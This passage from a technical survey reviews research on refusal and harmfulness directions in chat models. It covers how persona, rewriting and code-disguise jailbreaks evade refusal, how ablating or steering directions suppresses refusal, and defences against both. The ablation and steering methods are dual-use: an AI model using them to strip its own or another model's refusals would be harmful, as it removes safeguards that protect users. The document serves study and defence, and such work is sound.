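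The angle also depends on how researchers combine the activations of different tokens. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) computed two directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts in four small chat models. One used the last token of the prompt, as is usual for a refusal direction, and the other used each coordinate's highest value across the prompt's tokens. In the same layer, the two directions were on average 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.29.

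Both directions still detected harmful prompts well, even on activations combined in the other way, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llorente-Saguer concludes that this kind of probing finds a direction specific to the extraction method, not a unique feature of the model. Zhao and colleagues read harm and refusal at different tokens, so some of the angle between their directions may also come from the choice of token. All these angles also depend on using the ordinary dot product, and a model's predictions give no reason to prefer it over other inner products.

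Llorente-Saguer also found evidence for separation that does not depend on angles. Versions of the models without the refusal direction still contained information about harm. Probes detected harmful requests in these versions about as well as in the ordinary chat versions, with AUROC differing by at most 0.003.

### Coupling harm to refusal as a defence

Separation is useful to a developer who wants a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, but it may also help attackers. Chua and colleagues examined successful jailbreaks of three kinds at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. Their effects on the two signals, before the model wrote anything, were:

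| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a persona | High | Low |
| Rewrites the request | Low | High |
| Disguises the request as code | Low | Low |

The model complied with the rewritten requests even though the refusal signal was high. A high signal at that layer is evidently not enough to produce a refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one direction determines refusal.

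Harm became detectable again once the model started answering. When Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the response, those for the persona and rewriting attacks resembled those for ordinary harmful text. The code attacks gave a weaker signal that was still distinct from that of harmless text.

The defence fine-tunes the model so that harmful requests raise both signals and harmless requests raise neither. This training covers both the prompt and the response, so the model can still refuse later if it misses the harm at first. An added penalty keeps the model's predictions on harmless requests close to the original ones. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the tuned models refused fewer harmless requests than the originals. The cosine between the two directions rose in the trained layers, as intended.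 Because the fine-tuning also included ordinary examples of refusals, the coupling may not explain all of the improvement.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of request. Seven concerned safety or content policy, including crime, hate speech and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The other four were incomplete requests, unanswerable questions, tasks that need an ability the model lacks, and questions that treat the model as a person.

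In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but they varied widely. The cosine was 0.92 between the directions for crime and hate speech, and 0.13 between those for general safety refusals and incomplete requests. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise alone does not explain the differences between categories.

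A cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions doesn't show that the categories have anything in common beyond differing from the harmless prompts, because the method tends to produce that value. Ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. The mean activations of the harmless prompts and of any two of these categories form a triangle. If all three means are equally far apart, the two directions that start at the harmless mean are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5.

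Joad and colleagues then steered the model along each direction and tested it on 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Steering strength | Safety directions: correct refusals | Safety directions: over-refusals | Other directions: correct refusals | Other directions: over-refusals |
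|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97% | 21–29% | 89–95% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 95–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

They conclude that all the directions have nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. This is clearest at high strengths, where the model refuses almost everything. At a strength of 30, the safety directions caused noticeably more over-refusal. At a strength of 10, over-refusal was well below the unsteered model's 50%, which also does not fit a steady rise.

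The directions differed more in how they led the model to explain its refusals. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, all the refusals they classified cited the model's limited abilities. In Llama, the direction for the same category most often produced explanations about safety, so the link between direction and refusal style differs between the two models.

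Ablation separated the categories more clearly than steering did. With a safety-derived direction removed, Gemma refused almost no requests in most safety categories but still refused 34–45% of requests in the four other categories. Refusal may therefore look like one direction when researchers add a vector but like several when they remove one.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain the similar steering results. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best distinguished refused harmful prompts from accepted harmless ones. At layer 20 of Gemma, any two lists had between 767 and 977 features in common. They describe this as a shared core of refusal features with a tail of specialised ones, such as those for harassment or audio transcription. On this account, steering along any of the directions activates much of the same core.

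The stated size of that core, 893 features at layer 20, is inconsistent with the paper's other counts. A feature in all 11 lists must also be in any two of them, so the core can have at most 767 features, which would still be most of each list. A more serious problem is that some shared features have no clear meaning. A language model gave one feature a label about harmful public communications after examining its strongest examples across all the data, but a label about unsupported types of media after seeing examples from only one category. Such a feature is weak evidence that the two kinds of refusal have a common cause.

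### Does refusal add to harm?

Suppose harm and refusal were two directions that simply add. Refusing would then shift the average activation in the same way for harmful and harmless prompts:

mean(refused harmful) − mean(accepted harmful) = mean(refused harmless) − mean(accepted harmless)

Joad and colleagues measured the difference between refusing and accepting in Gemma, separately for harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine between the two differences was only about 0.28. Noise explains part of the gap from 1 but probably not most of it, since repeated estimates of the same difference had average cosines of 0.86 for harmful prompts and 0.77 for harmless ones. In this model, the difference between refusing and accepting seems to depend on whether the request is harmful.

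The measurements also conflict with one of the clustering results from Zhao and colleagues, who found that in Llama and Qwen, refused harmless prompts tended to be closer to refused harmful prompts than to accepted harmless ones at the end of the prompt. In Gemma, the direction from accepted harmless to refused harmless prompts had a cosine of about 0.1 with the direction from accepted harmless to refused harmful prompts. Let D be the distance from the accepted harmless mean to the refused harmful mean. To be closer to the refused harmful mean, the refused harmless mean would have to lie more than D/2 along the line between the other two. With a cosine of 0.1, this would put it more than 5D from the accepted harmless mean, which is implausible. Differences in the models or prompts used by the two studies could explain the conflict.

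### Refusal cones and representational independence

Averages over prompts are not the only way to find directions. For *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, researchers used an optimiser to search for directions that have the desired effects on refusal while changing answers to harmless requests as little as possible. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every vector of the form

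r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

except zero, where the vectors bᵢ are perpendicular to one another. With two such vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The weights have to be non-negative because a negative weight could reduce refusal while the others increase it.

The search found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the cone gained dimensions, but more slowly in larger models. A likely reason is that larger models have more room for perpendicular directions. The activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model have 5,120 dimensions, compared with 1,536 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

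The edges of a cone are at right angles to each other, yet steering along any of them affects refusal. Two directions can therefore have a cosine near zero and still affect the same behavior. This makes the low cosine between harm and refusal weaker evidence that they are distinct, and the reply inversion test is better evidence.

Perpendicular directions can also influence each other through later layers. Suppose an activation is (1, 0.4), and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second. The second coordinate normally becomes 0.9, but it stays at 0.4 if a researcher ablates the first coordinate (sets it to zero) beforehand. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

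*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* calls two directions representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer considered. This differs slightly from requiring unchanged projections, because a cosine also depends on the activation's length. For instance, ablating the first coordinate of (3, 4) leaves the second at 4 but raises the activation's cosine with the second axis from 0.8 to 1. The difference is small if the ablated component is a small part of the activation.

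The researchers found several refusal directions that nearly met this condition. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect, but ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, which suggests that they act through partly separate mechanisms. However, all the searches used the same target responses, so the researchers may have missed mechanisms behind other kinds of refusal.

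### Persona

Steering a model's persona can also affect refusal, even though the persona direction is not closely aligned with the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along the persona direction reduced the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. In Llama, 56% of the steered model's replies fell into a "degenerate" category that included incoherent text, so much of the drop was not real compliance.

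Adding the refusal direction at an early layer did not restore refusal in the steered models, but adding it at late layers restored some of it. Zhong and Li infer that persona acts after the model has computed the refusal signal and determines whether that signal reaches the output.

In the steered Llama model, removing the persona direction two layers after it was added restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at the same layer where it was added brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this is a weaker test because it mostly cancelled the steering.

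Persona steering could also change refusals directly, despite the low cosines. Steering by α along a persona direction whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.18 lowers the projection onto the refusal direction by 0.18α, which could be large when the steering is strong. Whatever the mechanism, a developer who changes a model's persona may change its refusals too, even if the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

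### Harm across a conversation

Each message in a conversation may look harmless while the whole adds up to a harmful request. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied three ways of spreading an attack over several turns, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Harmful and harmless conversations generally became easier to distinguish as they went on. Probes worked best when the model was given the full history, and less well when it was given only the latest message.

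Husieva and Alvarez found that the harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with a direction separating successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a stand-in for refusal. This fits the idea that a model can detect harm without refusing. However, they compared attacks with ordinary dialogues, so the harmfulness directions may partly capture the style of an attack. Directions from different attack methods had low-to-moderate cosine similarities, which is consistent with this. Husieva and Alvarez did not steer the models, so they could not show whether the models use these directions.

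### Topic as a confounder

Harmful and harmless prompt sets usually differ in subject. Arditi and colleagues took harmful prompts from AdvBench and three other collections of dangerous requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general-purpose instructions. Several later studies used AdvBench with Alpaca or a similar set. The harmful prompts are often about weapons, hacking and fraud, while the harmless ones are often about everyday tasks. A difference in means also picks up this difference in subject, as in the earlier chemistry example.

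The sets of harmful and harmless prompts can also differ in trivial ways. Llorente-Saguer noticed that AdvBench prompts all end with a full stop, while Alpaca instructions typically do not, so a classifier can separate the two almost perfectly by checking only the final punctuation. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before running experiments. Without this step, a direction read at the last token of the instruction could largely reflect whether that token is a full stop.

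Many small differences in topic can add up. Suppose a is the harm direction and b₁, b₂ and so on are topic directions, all perpendicular and of length one. If Δₖ is the difference between the shares of harmful and harmless prompts on topic k, the measured direction is

v = a + Δ₁b₁ + Δ₂b₂ + …

and its cosine with the true harm direction is 1/√(1 + ΣΔₖ²). One topic with a difference of 0.5 lowers the cosine to 0.89. Ten topics with a difference of 0.3 each, which is possible if prompts can have several topics, lower it to 0.73.

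Topic could explain some of the evidence for a harmfulness direction. Accepted harmful prompts might cluster with refused harmful ones because both are about weapons or crime. In the reply inversion test, adding a weapons direction to a question about cake could also make the model answer that the request might cause harm. Topic is a weaker explanation for the clustering of refused harmless prompts. Models often refuse harmless requests because the requests mention something that sounds dangerous, yet the representations of these prompts at the end of the instruction tended to be closer to those of ordinary harmless prompts.

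A better test would use equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests on each topic, with similar wording. A request to pick a stranger's lock could be paired with one to repair the requester's own lock. Researchers could then compare the direction computed from these requests with the usual one. If the cosine similarity between the two were near 1, topic would have contributed little to the usual direction. If it were much lower, steering along the usual direction would also be changing the topic signal. Researchers could also compute the direction from some topics and test it on others, since a direction that mainly represented topic would probably do worse on new ones.

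No study described here makes that comparison directly, and the partial checks are mixed:

- Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on other data that included 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The average AUROC across 12 models was 0.98, which is hard to explain by obvious topic words alone. At a threshold with 1% false alarms, however, the directions missed about a fifth of harmful prompts.
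- Husieva and Alvarez used harmful and harmless goals on matched topics and could still distinguish them. They did not compare the result with a direction from unmatched goals, so the size of the topic effect remains unknown.
- Joad and colleagues sorted the prompts in their 11 refusal categories into 18 subject areas. No area made up more than 12% of the total, and politics and law appeared in every category. This makes it unlikely that topic alone explains the differences between the categories. But they did not classify the harmless prompts, so the check does not show whether topic contributes to the contrast between refused and accepted prompts.

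Joad and colleagues also changed the kind of refusal each prompt called for while keeping its topic. In one case, they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, computed a new direction and steered Gemma along it. The number of refusals that cited the model's abilities rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites from other categories to safety raised the number of safety explanations from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance. Two other rewrites had no measurable effect.

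They conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, not the topic. But the "before" figures come from the unsteered model, so some of the change may come from steering itself. Comparing the directions for the original and rewritten prompts at the same steering strength would better test what the rewriting changed.

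## What steering a safety concept does to other abilities

The angle between two concept directions is only indirect evidence of side effects. Steering a model along one concept and measuring how its other behaviour changes is a more direct test. In open models with up to 32 billion parameters, steering usually left scores on multiple-choice reasoning tests almost unchanged, but it often changed other safety-related behaviour, sometimes by tens of percentage points. Developers can avoid some of these side effects by choosing the steering vector more carefully.

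### A benchmark of side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three small chat models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and tested them on 18 datasets. The datasets cover nine areas, which the benchmark calls perspectives:

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias and implicit bias
- hallucinations that conflict with a given text, and hallucinations about outside facts
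- social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand
- reasoning
- honesty
- moral and political judgement

The team steered the models to suppress refusal and to reduce each kind of hallucination and bias. They compared five methods.

| Method | How it finds the direction | What it does with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference in means | Ablates it throughout the model |
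| ACE | Difference in means | Resets that component to its average for the contrast group |
| CAA | Difference in means, using multiple-choice prompts | Adds it at the tokens after the instruction |
| PCA | Direction in which the activations vary most | Adds it at every token |
| LAT | Direction in which differences between random pairs vary most | Adds it at several layers |

For each method, they tried many layers and strengths and kept the setting that worked best on validation prompts. They rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed limit.

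Let y be a model's score on a dataset before steering and y′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The benchmark then uses two measures:

effectiveness = mean of (y′ − y)/(1 − y), over the datasets for the target

entanglement = √(mean of (y′ − y)²), over all the other datasets

For example, raising a target score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%, so the effectiveness is 0.5. Entanglement is a typical size of the unintended changes, with large changes counting for more because the changes are squared. It is 9.5 points if the score on one of ten datasets falls by 30 points and the others stay the same, or if all ten scores change by 9.5 points.

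ACE and DIM suppressed refusal well, with effectiveness above 50% on Llama and Qwen. No method was more than 20% effective on bias, partly because the models already scored well on it. The table shows entanglement in percentage points, combined across models and methods. It leaves out political views because a shift in either direction isn't counted as harmful.

| Area affected | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
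|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Individual results were much more extreme. Social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Steering Llama towards better moral judgement raised its morality score by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods also made it more biased.

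The averages probably understate the side effects of a method that works, because they include three methods that hardly suppressed refusal and so were less likely to damage anything else. On validation prompts, the models complied with only 1–7% of harmful requests under those three methods, which add a vector, compared with 54–80% under ACE and DIM. For Gemma, every DIM setting for refusal exceeded the limit on changes to ordinary predictions, so that combination is missing.

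The benchmark also tests suppressing refusal but not strengthening it. Siu and colleagues left out the second intervention because adding the refusal direction is known to make models refuse everything. Their refusal results therefore describe the side effects of removing a safeguard, and strengthening one may have different side effects.

### Reasoning scores

The reasoning tests were GPQA, which has expert-level questions in fields such as physics and biology, and ARC-C, which needs only basic inference. Entanglement averaged between 0.8 and 1.1 points across the two. Siu and colleagues single out GPQA as the exception to the widespread changes that came with suppressing refusal. But even if GPQA did not change, an average of 0.9 points would mean that ARC-C typically changed by only about 1.3.

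This is good evidence that steering did not erase the knowledge these tests require. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the models had to answer each multiple-choice question with a single token and so could not work through several steps, where small errors could build up.

An extra test used 180 questions about long documents. Steering changed scores by at most 6.1 points, or 11 questions. Llama's score before steering was 26.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so it had little room to fall.

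### Harmful and beneficial changes

Entanglement includes improvements as well as losses. When Siu and colleagues separated the two, harmful changes made up 84.3% of the sum of squared changes. Of the 990 individual changes, 515 (52%) were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. These figures would be consistent with the typical harmful change being nearly twice as large as the typical beneficial one.

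Suppressing refusal mostly worsened social behaviours, where harmful changes made up 99% of the effect, but mostly improved honesty, where they made up only 30%. The social behaviour results are among the less certain, because they come from about 110 prompts per behaviour and rely on a language model as judge. In earlier tests, that judge agreed with people less closely than the judges used for refusal and hallucination did.

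Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible explanation for the side effects, but make no causal claim. They say that testing it would require isolating the overlapping features and showing that the steering direction acts on them. They also list several explanations for the differences between methods, but their data can't distinguish between them. The damage might come from shared directions, from correlated topics in the prompts used to find the directions, or from later layers. The benchmark also has no comparison with random vectors of the same size, so some of the changes may be ones that any disturbance of that strength would cause.

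### Vectors for unrelated traits can weaken refusal

In the benchmark, steering against bias or hallucination barely affected refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects from steering six chat models towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait and the model, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50.

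The test conditions probably explain much of the difference. The largest changes came from combining harmful requests with standard jailbreak prompts. Without the jailbreak prompts, changes were typically below 15 points. Siu and colleagues used no jailbreak prompts and rejected any setting that noticeably changed ordinary answers.

The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally increased harmful compliance, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems reduced it. The vector's cosine with the refusal direction was a much better guide. Li and colleagues fitted a line for each model:

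change in harmful compliance per unit of steering strength = γ₀ + γ₁·cos(v, r)

In this fit, v is the steering vector and r is the refusal direction. A negative γ₁ means that vectors pointing away from r weaken refusal. The table shows the fits for one jailbreak prompt. Its last column shows how much the average effect on harmful compliance shrank when the team removed the part of v along r before steering. That average covers harmful requests with no jailbreak prompt and with each of two jailbreak prompts.

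| Model | Correlation | γ₁ | Reduction in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.15 | 1.5 | 10.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.93 | −36.5 | 24.6% |
| Gemma-7B | −0.93 | −82.1 | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.92 | −125.2 | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.95 | −180.7 | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.94 | −193.4 | 19.1% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, lowering the cosine by 0.1 is associated with an extra 12.5 points of harmful compliance per unit of steering strength. The cosine accounts for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in every model except the smallest. The samples are small, though, with only about nine vectors for the 3B model, judging by the p-value.

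Removing the part of v along r prevented only about a fifth of the damage, so the cosine may mainly be a marker of damage that other parts of v cause. A vector that points away from r may also point away from other directions that control refusal, such as those in the refusal cones described earlier, and its components along those directions remain after the component along r is removed. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that later layers could rebuild the removed component. Chance variation may also hide part of the benefit, because it contributes to the average size of the changes whatever the researchers remove.

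Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to how closely a steering vector v aligns with the refusal direction r, because γ₁ rises with model size. But the cosine between v and r ignores the length of v, whereas steering shifts the activations along r by strength × length × cosine. If larger models have longer steering vectors, γ₁ would rise even if their sensitivity stayed the same.

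### Learning which direction to remove

In August 2026, two of the same researchers reported a better way to repair a steering vector. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, let an optimiser choose the direction to remove. Their constrained ablation learns a unit vector u and replaces v with

v* = v − (v·u)u, rescaled to the original length of v

The optimiser looks for the u that best preserves refusal of harmful requests, subject to two constraints. The model's answers on prompts about the intended trait must stay close to those under the original vector, and the model must be no more likely to refuse harmless requests than it is without steering. The optimiser adjusts each constraint's weight during the search, raising it when the current vector violates that constraint.

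Li and Kasneci measured refusal during training using the probabilities of words such as "cannot" in the first four tokens of an answer. They used 1,844 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For each model, they repaired vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models complied with, averaged over the three traits and seven test conditions. The figures in brackets are for the worst combination of trait and condition.

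| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Removing the learned direction brought harmful compliance below the unsteered level in both Qwen models and to within a point of it in Llama. The improvement also held for three kinds of jailbreak that Li and Kasneci did not use in training. The repair was less complete under stronger steering. At 1.5 times the usual strength, the repaired corrigibility vector still raised Llama's harmful compliance by as much as 12.5 points in one condition, compared with 47.2 for the original vector.

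The repaired vectors mostly kept their effect on the intended traits. Another language model scored the traits on a ten-point scale, and the repaired vectors produced on average 104.9% of the original effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 112.6% in Llama and 87.6% in Qwen2.5-14B. In Qwen2.5-14B, the figure fell to about 75% when steering towards the trait, the direction in which the original vectors weakened refusal most. Some of the improvement in refusal in that model could therefore come from weaker steering.

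A further test on Qwen2.5-14B suggests that steering can avoid most of the loss of refusal while largely keeping its effect on the trait. For power-seeking, the original vector raised the trait score by 1.64 and harmful compliance by 9.85 points. With the strictest limit on changes to the trait, the repaired vector still raised the trait score by 1.52, and harmful compliance fell to 2.74 points below the unsteered level. Loosening the limit tenfold lowered harmful compliance by only another 1.26 points but cut the trait effect to 0.65.

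The training objective did not include general abilities, and steering with the repaired vector reduced them about as much as steering with the original. The next table covers MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions) and TriviaQA (factual questions). Each cell gives the average change in points when steering towards the three traits, first with the original vector and then with the repaired one.

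| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.2 / +0.8 | −0.5 / −0.2 | −1.6 / −1.8 |
| GSM8K | −0.5 / −0.2 | −0.7 / −0.5 | −6.1 / −6.7 |
| IFEval | −1.3 / −1.9 | −1.7 / −2.6 | −0.5 / −0.4 |
| TriviaQA | −0.4 / −0.9 | +1.1 / +1.0 | +0.3 / −0.5 |

Most changes are small, but Llama's score on GSM8K mathematics problems fell about six points from 81.9% with either vector, while its MMLU score fell by less than two. GSM8K problems take several steps, so this fits the concern that tests with one-token answers don't measure all of the damage to reasoning. Steering away from the traits did more harm to factual recall. In Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered the TriviaQA score by 9.5 points with the original self-awareness vector and by 7.9 with the repaired one.

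### What the learned direction proves about separability

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm to refusal comes from a separable component of the steering vector. Their results show that the traits and refusal are largely separable in function, because a different vector can produce nearly the same trait with little or no loss of refusal. The results are weaker evidence that the original vector contained a distinct component that harmed refusal.

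The reason is that removing one freely chosen direction and then restoring the length can turn v into any vector of the same length within 90 degrees of it. Suppose the first coordinate controls refusal and the second controls a trait. The vector v = (−0.6, 0.8) strengthens the trait but weakens refusal. Take u = (−0.8, 0.6), so that v·u = 0.96. Then

v − 0.96u = (0.168, 0.224)

Rescaling this to length one gives (0.6, 0.8). The push on the trait is unchanged, but the push on refusal has changed sign. The removed direction is neither the refusal direction nor a pure source of harm. The optimiser has in effect found a new steering vector in the same half of the space as the old one.

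This could explain why the repaired vectors brought harmful compliance below the unsteered level in the Qwen models. Removing a harmful component should only return compliance to that level, but these vectors seem to push the models towards refusal. The training objective rewards this because it keeps improving as refusal rises above its original level.

Li and Kasneci found that removing two, four or eight learned directions gave no better overall trade-off than removing one, which they take as support for a one-dimensional correction. But any vector that can be produced by removing several directions can also be produced by removing one, so this result is weak evidence about how many dimensions the harmful part has.

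Other results are also evidence against a single harmful direction shared by different vectors. The directions learned for different traits had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. When Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector, the rise in harmful compliance shrank from 10.6 points to 4.7. Removing a direction learned for that vector instead brought harmful compliance to 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

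The method worked even for a vector meant only to shorten answers. The original vector raised harmful compliance by 8.0 points, while the repaired one lowered it by 12.3 points and shortened answers just as much. Brevity and refusal have no obvious connection in meaning, so the original vector's damage to refusal was probably avoidable. This fits the earlier argument that steering vectors are not identifiable.

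### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional steering applies the same steering vector to fewer prompts. The model computes the cosine between a prompt's activation and a condition vector, and steers only if the cosine is on the chosen side of a threshold. To suppress refusal, for instance, it would steer only on prompts that look harmful, so that its answers to ordinary questions don't change.

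Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with their standard setting and with steering that had no limit on changes to ordinary predictions. Removing the limit often more than doubled entanglement. For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as steering without the limit, but its entanglement was close to that of the standard setting. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three, with only slightly more entanglement. It did worse for bias, because those prompts resemble ordinary instructions and the condition triggered too often.

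Conditional steering still had some side effects. When used against one kind of hallucination, it made Llama more likely to comply with harmful requests, much more explicitly biased and less moral.

Conditional steering applies the vector only to prompts that a detector flags, so it can reduce average damage even if the concepts themselves are completely entangled. On flagged prompts, the vector still has all its usual effects, so the method's value depends on the detector. For refusal, the detectors in the benchmark had F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.997, where 1 means no errors. But they only had to distinguish harmful requests from Alpaca's general instructions, which also differ in topic. Harmless questions about weapons or poisons would be a harder test, and unwanted steering seems most likely on them.

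### Choosing the least disruptive edit

Another option is to reach the same alignment with the target direction while disturbing the rest of the activation as little as possible. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, call their version COAST. It starts from an activation h of length one and looks for a new activation x, also of length one, that has a chosen cosine with the target direction d. Among all such x, it minimises

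(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text

The matrix Σ penalizes changes more in directions where ordinary activations are typically large. Suppose h = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d = (0, 0, 1) and the required cosine with d is 0.6. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). If changes in the first coordinate are penalized nine times as heavily as changes in the second, a better choice is about (0.57, 0.56, 0.6). This has the same alignment with d but nearly preserves the first coordinate and changes the second more. Their combined penalty falls from 0.155 to 0.065.

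Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by suppressing refusal in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At the same rate of harmful compliance, accuracy on six general benchmarks was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain vector addition. Most of this advantage seems to come from preserving the activation's length. Slerp, the straight rotation in the example, also preserves length but ignores Σ, and it did almost as well.

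| Model | Harmful compliance: Slerp | Harmful compliance: COAST | Accuracy: Slerp | Accuracy: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

These figures are averages over steering strengths. COAST's most consistent advantage was in mathematics, where it scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than Slerp in all four models. With about 100 questions per benchmark, differences this small are uncertain.

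In Qwen2.5-14B, the cost measure had a correlation with accuracy stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. This is less informative than it sounds because the comparison varied the steering strength. Stronger steering raises this measure and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the size of the change would correlate with accuracy.

COAST may also protect the wrong abilities for some safety purposes. Because Σ comes from ordinary text, it gives little weight to directions that are rarely active. Damage to a rare ability, such as handling an unusual medical question safely, could therefore count as small. Nguyen and colleagues let users give chosen features more weight, but users must then know which features to protect.

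### Separating false refusals from justified ones

A developer may want a model to refuse fewer harmless requests without also accepting more harmful ones. A false-refusal vector is one way to attempt this. Let f be the difference in mean activations between harmless requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it accepts. The developer removes the part of f that lies along the ordinary refusal direction r, which has length one:

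f′ = f − (f·r)r

Ablating f′ then leaves the activation's projection onto r unchanged at that layer, although later layers may still mix the two. This ablation can achieve more when f and r overlap less. With a cosine of 0.1, f′ keeps 99.5% of the length of f, but with a cosine of 0.9 it keeps only 44%, and ablating it cannot remove most of what distinguishes false refusals. The cosine of about 0.1 that Joad and colleagues measured in Gemma would make Gemma a promising case. The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen suggest more overlap in those models.

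Ordinary steering tends to change justified refusals and false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) together. Li and colleagues found that a self-awareness vector, which points away from the refusal direction in the Qwen models, reduced both. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points toward the refusal direction, sharply increased false refusals.

Constrained ablation can weaken the link. In Llama, Li and Kasneci repaired a corrigibility vector with and without a constraint on false refusals. With the constraint, harmful compliance was 1.6 points above the unsteered level and false refusals were 1.8 points below theirs. Without it, harmful compliance was only 1.4 points lower than with it, while false refusals rose to 13.2 points above the unsteered level. When they also dropped the constraint on the trait, false refusals rose by 50.4 points because the model refused almost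 indiscriminately.

The separation was still incomplete. The original Llama vectors lowered false refusals on borderline prompts by 2.4 to 5.6 points. The repaired vectors lost 2.6 to 3.8 points of that reduction for corrigibility and power-seeking, and 4.2 points for self-awareness. Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as separable but "tightly entangled" with the parts that control the trait and appropriate refusal.

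### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every candidate vector on every ability takes a lot of compute. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asked whether simple statistics can identify the sparse autoencoder features that will steer cleanly, meaning that they change the output in a similar way in different contexts and disturb few other features.

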